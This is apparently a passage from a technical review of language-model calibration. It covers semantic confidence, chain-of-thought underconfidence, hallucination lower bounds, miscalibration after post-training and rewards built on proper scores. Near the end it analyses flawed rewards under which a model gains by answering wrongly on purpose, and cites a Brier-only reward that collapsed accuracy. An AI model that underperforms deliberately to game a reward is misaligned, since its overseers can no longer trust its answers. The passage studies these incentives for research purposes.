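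The errors in the table come from a version of ECE that averages over predictions within about 0.05 of each other. A value of 0.02 guarantees only that the lower distance from calibration is at most 0.07. Sampling also adds noise and bias. With 50 samples, the estimate of a true share of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.07. The largest group's share tends to be too high when no answer stands out. If ten answers are equally likely, the largest group averages about 17 per cent of the samples instead of 10.

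*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, presented at the same 2026 conference, reports by contrast that semantic confidences computed at a fixed temperature are systematically miscalibrated, and that tuning a single temperature helps. Nakkiran and colleagues also use a fixed temperature of 1, but at that temperature sampling reproduces the distribution that pretraining optimised. Their theory doesn't guarantee calibration at any other temperature. If retuning from a temperature of 1 substantially improved a base model's test loss on short answers, that would count against the conjecture.

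### Chain of thought

On mathematics problems, the same base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60 per cent of its attempts and spreads the rest over many wrong ones. Its confidence is 0.6, but if the most common answer is right on 95 per cent of such questions, the best tilt would lower the loss by 0.33 per question, which is a large improvement. According to the theory, the model cannot make this change because it would need to predict its final answer before doing the reasoning.

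#### Predicting calibration without labels

To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how well a model can predict its own answers. They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question and kept only the final answers. They then trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, to produce those answers directly from the question. The adapter's average log loss minus the entropy of the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and the adapter's predictions, which is zero if the adapter predicts perfectly.

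The experiment covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with each of the three response styles. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter's predictions were close. The predictions were poor and the calibration errors high for the chain-of-thought runs and for the smallest model answering in sentences.

The procedure never uses the correct answers, so it avoids the circularity of explaining calibration by a gap measured on labelled data. However, the 15 points come from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern is the difference between reasoning and not reasoning. The smallest model is more informative because its response style alone would not have distinguished it.

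#### Confidence after the reasoning

One can also let the model reason once and read off the probability of its final answer token, which tends to give far higher confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined why, using classification tasks. It took cases where a model was almost certain of its label, replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to the opposite label, and checked whether the prediction flipped. It concludes that the label's probability measures how strongly the reasoning indicates that label, rather than how likely the label is to be correct.

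This is compatible with next-token calibration. In the training text, a worked solution usually determines the answer that follows it, so a probability near 1 is appropriate. Pretraining does not calibrate the model on solutions it wrote itself, which contain different mistakes from those in the training text.

The two measures can therefore err in opposite directions for the same model. If six of ten attempts end in the same answer, the semantic confidence is 0.6, but each attempt may assign its own answer a probability of 0.99. This difference might explain why *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found base models severely overconfident on mathematical reasoning, with an ECE above 0.3 for every model, while Nakkiran and colleagues found them underconfident.

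### The rescaling argument for whole texts

The rescaling argument of Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, is a simpler version of the same idea for complete texts. Their measure of miscalibration is δ = |q − r|, where q is the model's total probability for the texts above a threshold and r is the true total. Rescaling those texts by a factor s changes the cross-entropy by

ln(1 − q + qs) − r·ln s.

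This is the formula for tilts with τ = ln s, so δ must again be zero at a local minimum in a family that includes the rescalings.

The term matters because it appears in their lower bound on hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. They use the language model as a classifier that accepts a text if its probability exceeds the threshold, and they test it on an equal mixture of valid texts and random errors. They prove that

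error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid texts / erroneous texts) − δ.

A model cannot classify facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, unless they appear in its training data. A version of the theorem for such facts uses the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. If this share is 20 per cent among 100 million examples, and each question has 364 wrong answers, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ with at least 99 per cent probability. A base model with a small δ must therefore make errors, even if all its training data are true.

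#### How much optimisation δ requires

We cannot tell from this argument how small δ will be when training stops. The best s lowers the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between r and q, treated as the probabilities of a yes-or-no event. With q = 0.6 and r = 0.5, this is 0.02 per text, or 0.00002 per token for a text of 1,000 tokens. Training could easily fail to achieve such a small reduction.

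By the same token-by-token calculation as before, a model approximating the rescaling must also keep estimating the probability that the finished text will be above the threshold. This may be easy for a short answer, but for a long document the model would have to predict how probable all of its later choices will be.

There is evidence that language models do leave related improvements unused. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of generated text, a measure of its unpredictability, drifted upwards as the text grew longer. It also proved that a tilt with one adjustable parameter could correct the entropy and improve the model's loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compared models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that this error accumulated at nearly the same rate in the larger models as in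 the smaller ones. Cao also proved that the entropy can be reduced without raising the log loss, given a procedure that can predict the future entropy of a text. As with chain of thought, the correction depends on predicting what the model has yet to write.

These results concern entropy, so they do not show that δ is large. Anyone with access to the model and its training data can estimate δ by comparing the fractions of training texts and generated texts that are above the threshold. A small δ would be only weak evidence of a good model, because a model that gives every text the same probability has δ = 0, as Kalai and colleagues note.

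#### Does miscalibration prevent hallucination?

The earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) observed that its result was consistent with developers' use of further training that reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. Greater miscalibration (a larger δ) weakens the lower bound on the error rate, but this does not imply that miscalibration reduces errors.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the framework of the 2023 paper to identify a more direct cause of hallucination, which they call innovation and define as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Calibration leads to hallucination because a calibrated model must innovate when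 the training data omit a substantial part of the truth. Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing new statements.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in a small synthetic world where every true fact is known. Adding the random noise that developers use to protect the privacy of training data made the model less calibrated, and it hallucinated more as the noise increased. Upweighting, another change to training, reduced hallucination modestly and unevenly.

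### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example responses, which still minimises cross-entropy, and then apply reinforcement learning or a related method. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, which in general is not a proper score. Suppose one answer has a 60 per cent chance of being correct and another has a 40 per cent chance. A model that gives them in those proportions is correct 52 per cent of the time, while a model that always gives the first is correct 60 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 for each correct answer therefore favours a model that puts all its probability on the first answer, even though that answer is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

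Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is consistent with the theory, although all three versions come from one base model. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites a broader finding by Zhou and colleagues that DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods damage calibration, and that supervised fine-tuning afterwards restores it.

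Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration even with a proper loss, because the fine-tuning examples may differ from the questions used to measure calibration. In their preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute miscalibration to reinforcement learning in particular, but the abstract of their conference version refers to instruction-tuning procedures in general.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They gave base and tuned versions of six models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The table shows averages calculated from their results.

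| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training itself causes most of the miscalibration. It raises squared loss even though it improves accuracy, so the harm from miscalibration outweighs the gain from better answers. In the chat format, the tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters has an ECE of 0.42, about equal to its error rate, as would happen if it gave every answer a probability of 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many tuned models also put nearly all the probability on one option, though the Mistral models did not.

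Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how likely a given answer was to be correct. The tuned models expressed more confidence when the answer appeared as their own response than when it appeared in the user's message. With one method, which measures confidence as the probability of the word "true", the average difference was 0.16. Putting the answer in the user's message reduced the ECE by about 0.10 on average, without retraining.

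Even base models did poorly when asked to state a percentage. Their ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, compared with at most 0.103 when measured from the probabilities of the answer options. Nakkiran and colleagues make no prediction about stated confidence. Pretraining gives little reason to expect it to be calibrated, since the percentages people write in text describe their own confidence, not the model's.

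### Rewards based on proper scores

If the reward is the problem, one remedy is to reward calibration. Suppose that a model chooses option a with probability p_a, and that c_a is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open implementation that rewards the chosen option with c_a − p_a. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln p_a. The expected update is

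Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)²,

which is half the step that gradient descent would take on the squared loss. The method must hold the reward fixed when it takes the gradient. If it also differentiated the p_a inside the reward, the best prediction for two options with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would be 0.65 and 0.35.

Open-ended reasoning has no short list of options. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method for this case, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a stated confidence q, and receives

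c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence is therefore q = p, and the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this kind of guarantee holds for a particular class of proper scores.

Not every proper score works. If log loss replaces the squared loss, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, earns a reward of zero, so the model would do better on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason for preferring the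 squared loss, which is bounded. But a bounded loss can still create this incentive. If the reward were c − 2(q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one and q is the stated confidence, honest reporting would have an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative for every p between 0 and ½.

Rewarding only the squared loss removes the incentive to be correct. If a model reports its true probability p of being correct, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports such an outcome for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics problems. With a reward based on the Brier score, the model's ECE was below 0.01, but its accuracy was below 2 per cent.

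The guarantee for RLCR assumes that training finds the best possible behaviour, but the equivalence between calibration and local optimality shows that a weaker condition is enough. Changing the stated confidence after the answer is complete does not affect whether the answer is correct, so it changes only the squared-loss term. If no allowed post-processing of q would raise the expected reward by more than γ, then the smCE of the stated confidences is at most √γ. Such a change should be much easier for a model to make than tilting the probabilities of whole answers, because it involves only the few tokens that state the number and comes after all the reasoning.

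This reward gives the weakest incentive to improve accuracy on the hardest questions. When q = p, the expected reward is p², so raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.0021, compared with 0.01 under a plain correctness reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods of optimising correctness and calibration together could not remove overconfidence without noticeably reducing performance, and this weak incentive may be part of the reason.

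*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the distribution of sampled answers rather than a stated confidence. It rewards correctness, agreement among correct responses to the same question, and disagreement among incorrect ones. The paper reports lower ECE and better separation of right from wrong answers, with confidence computed from the entropy of the answer groups.
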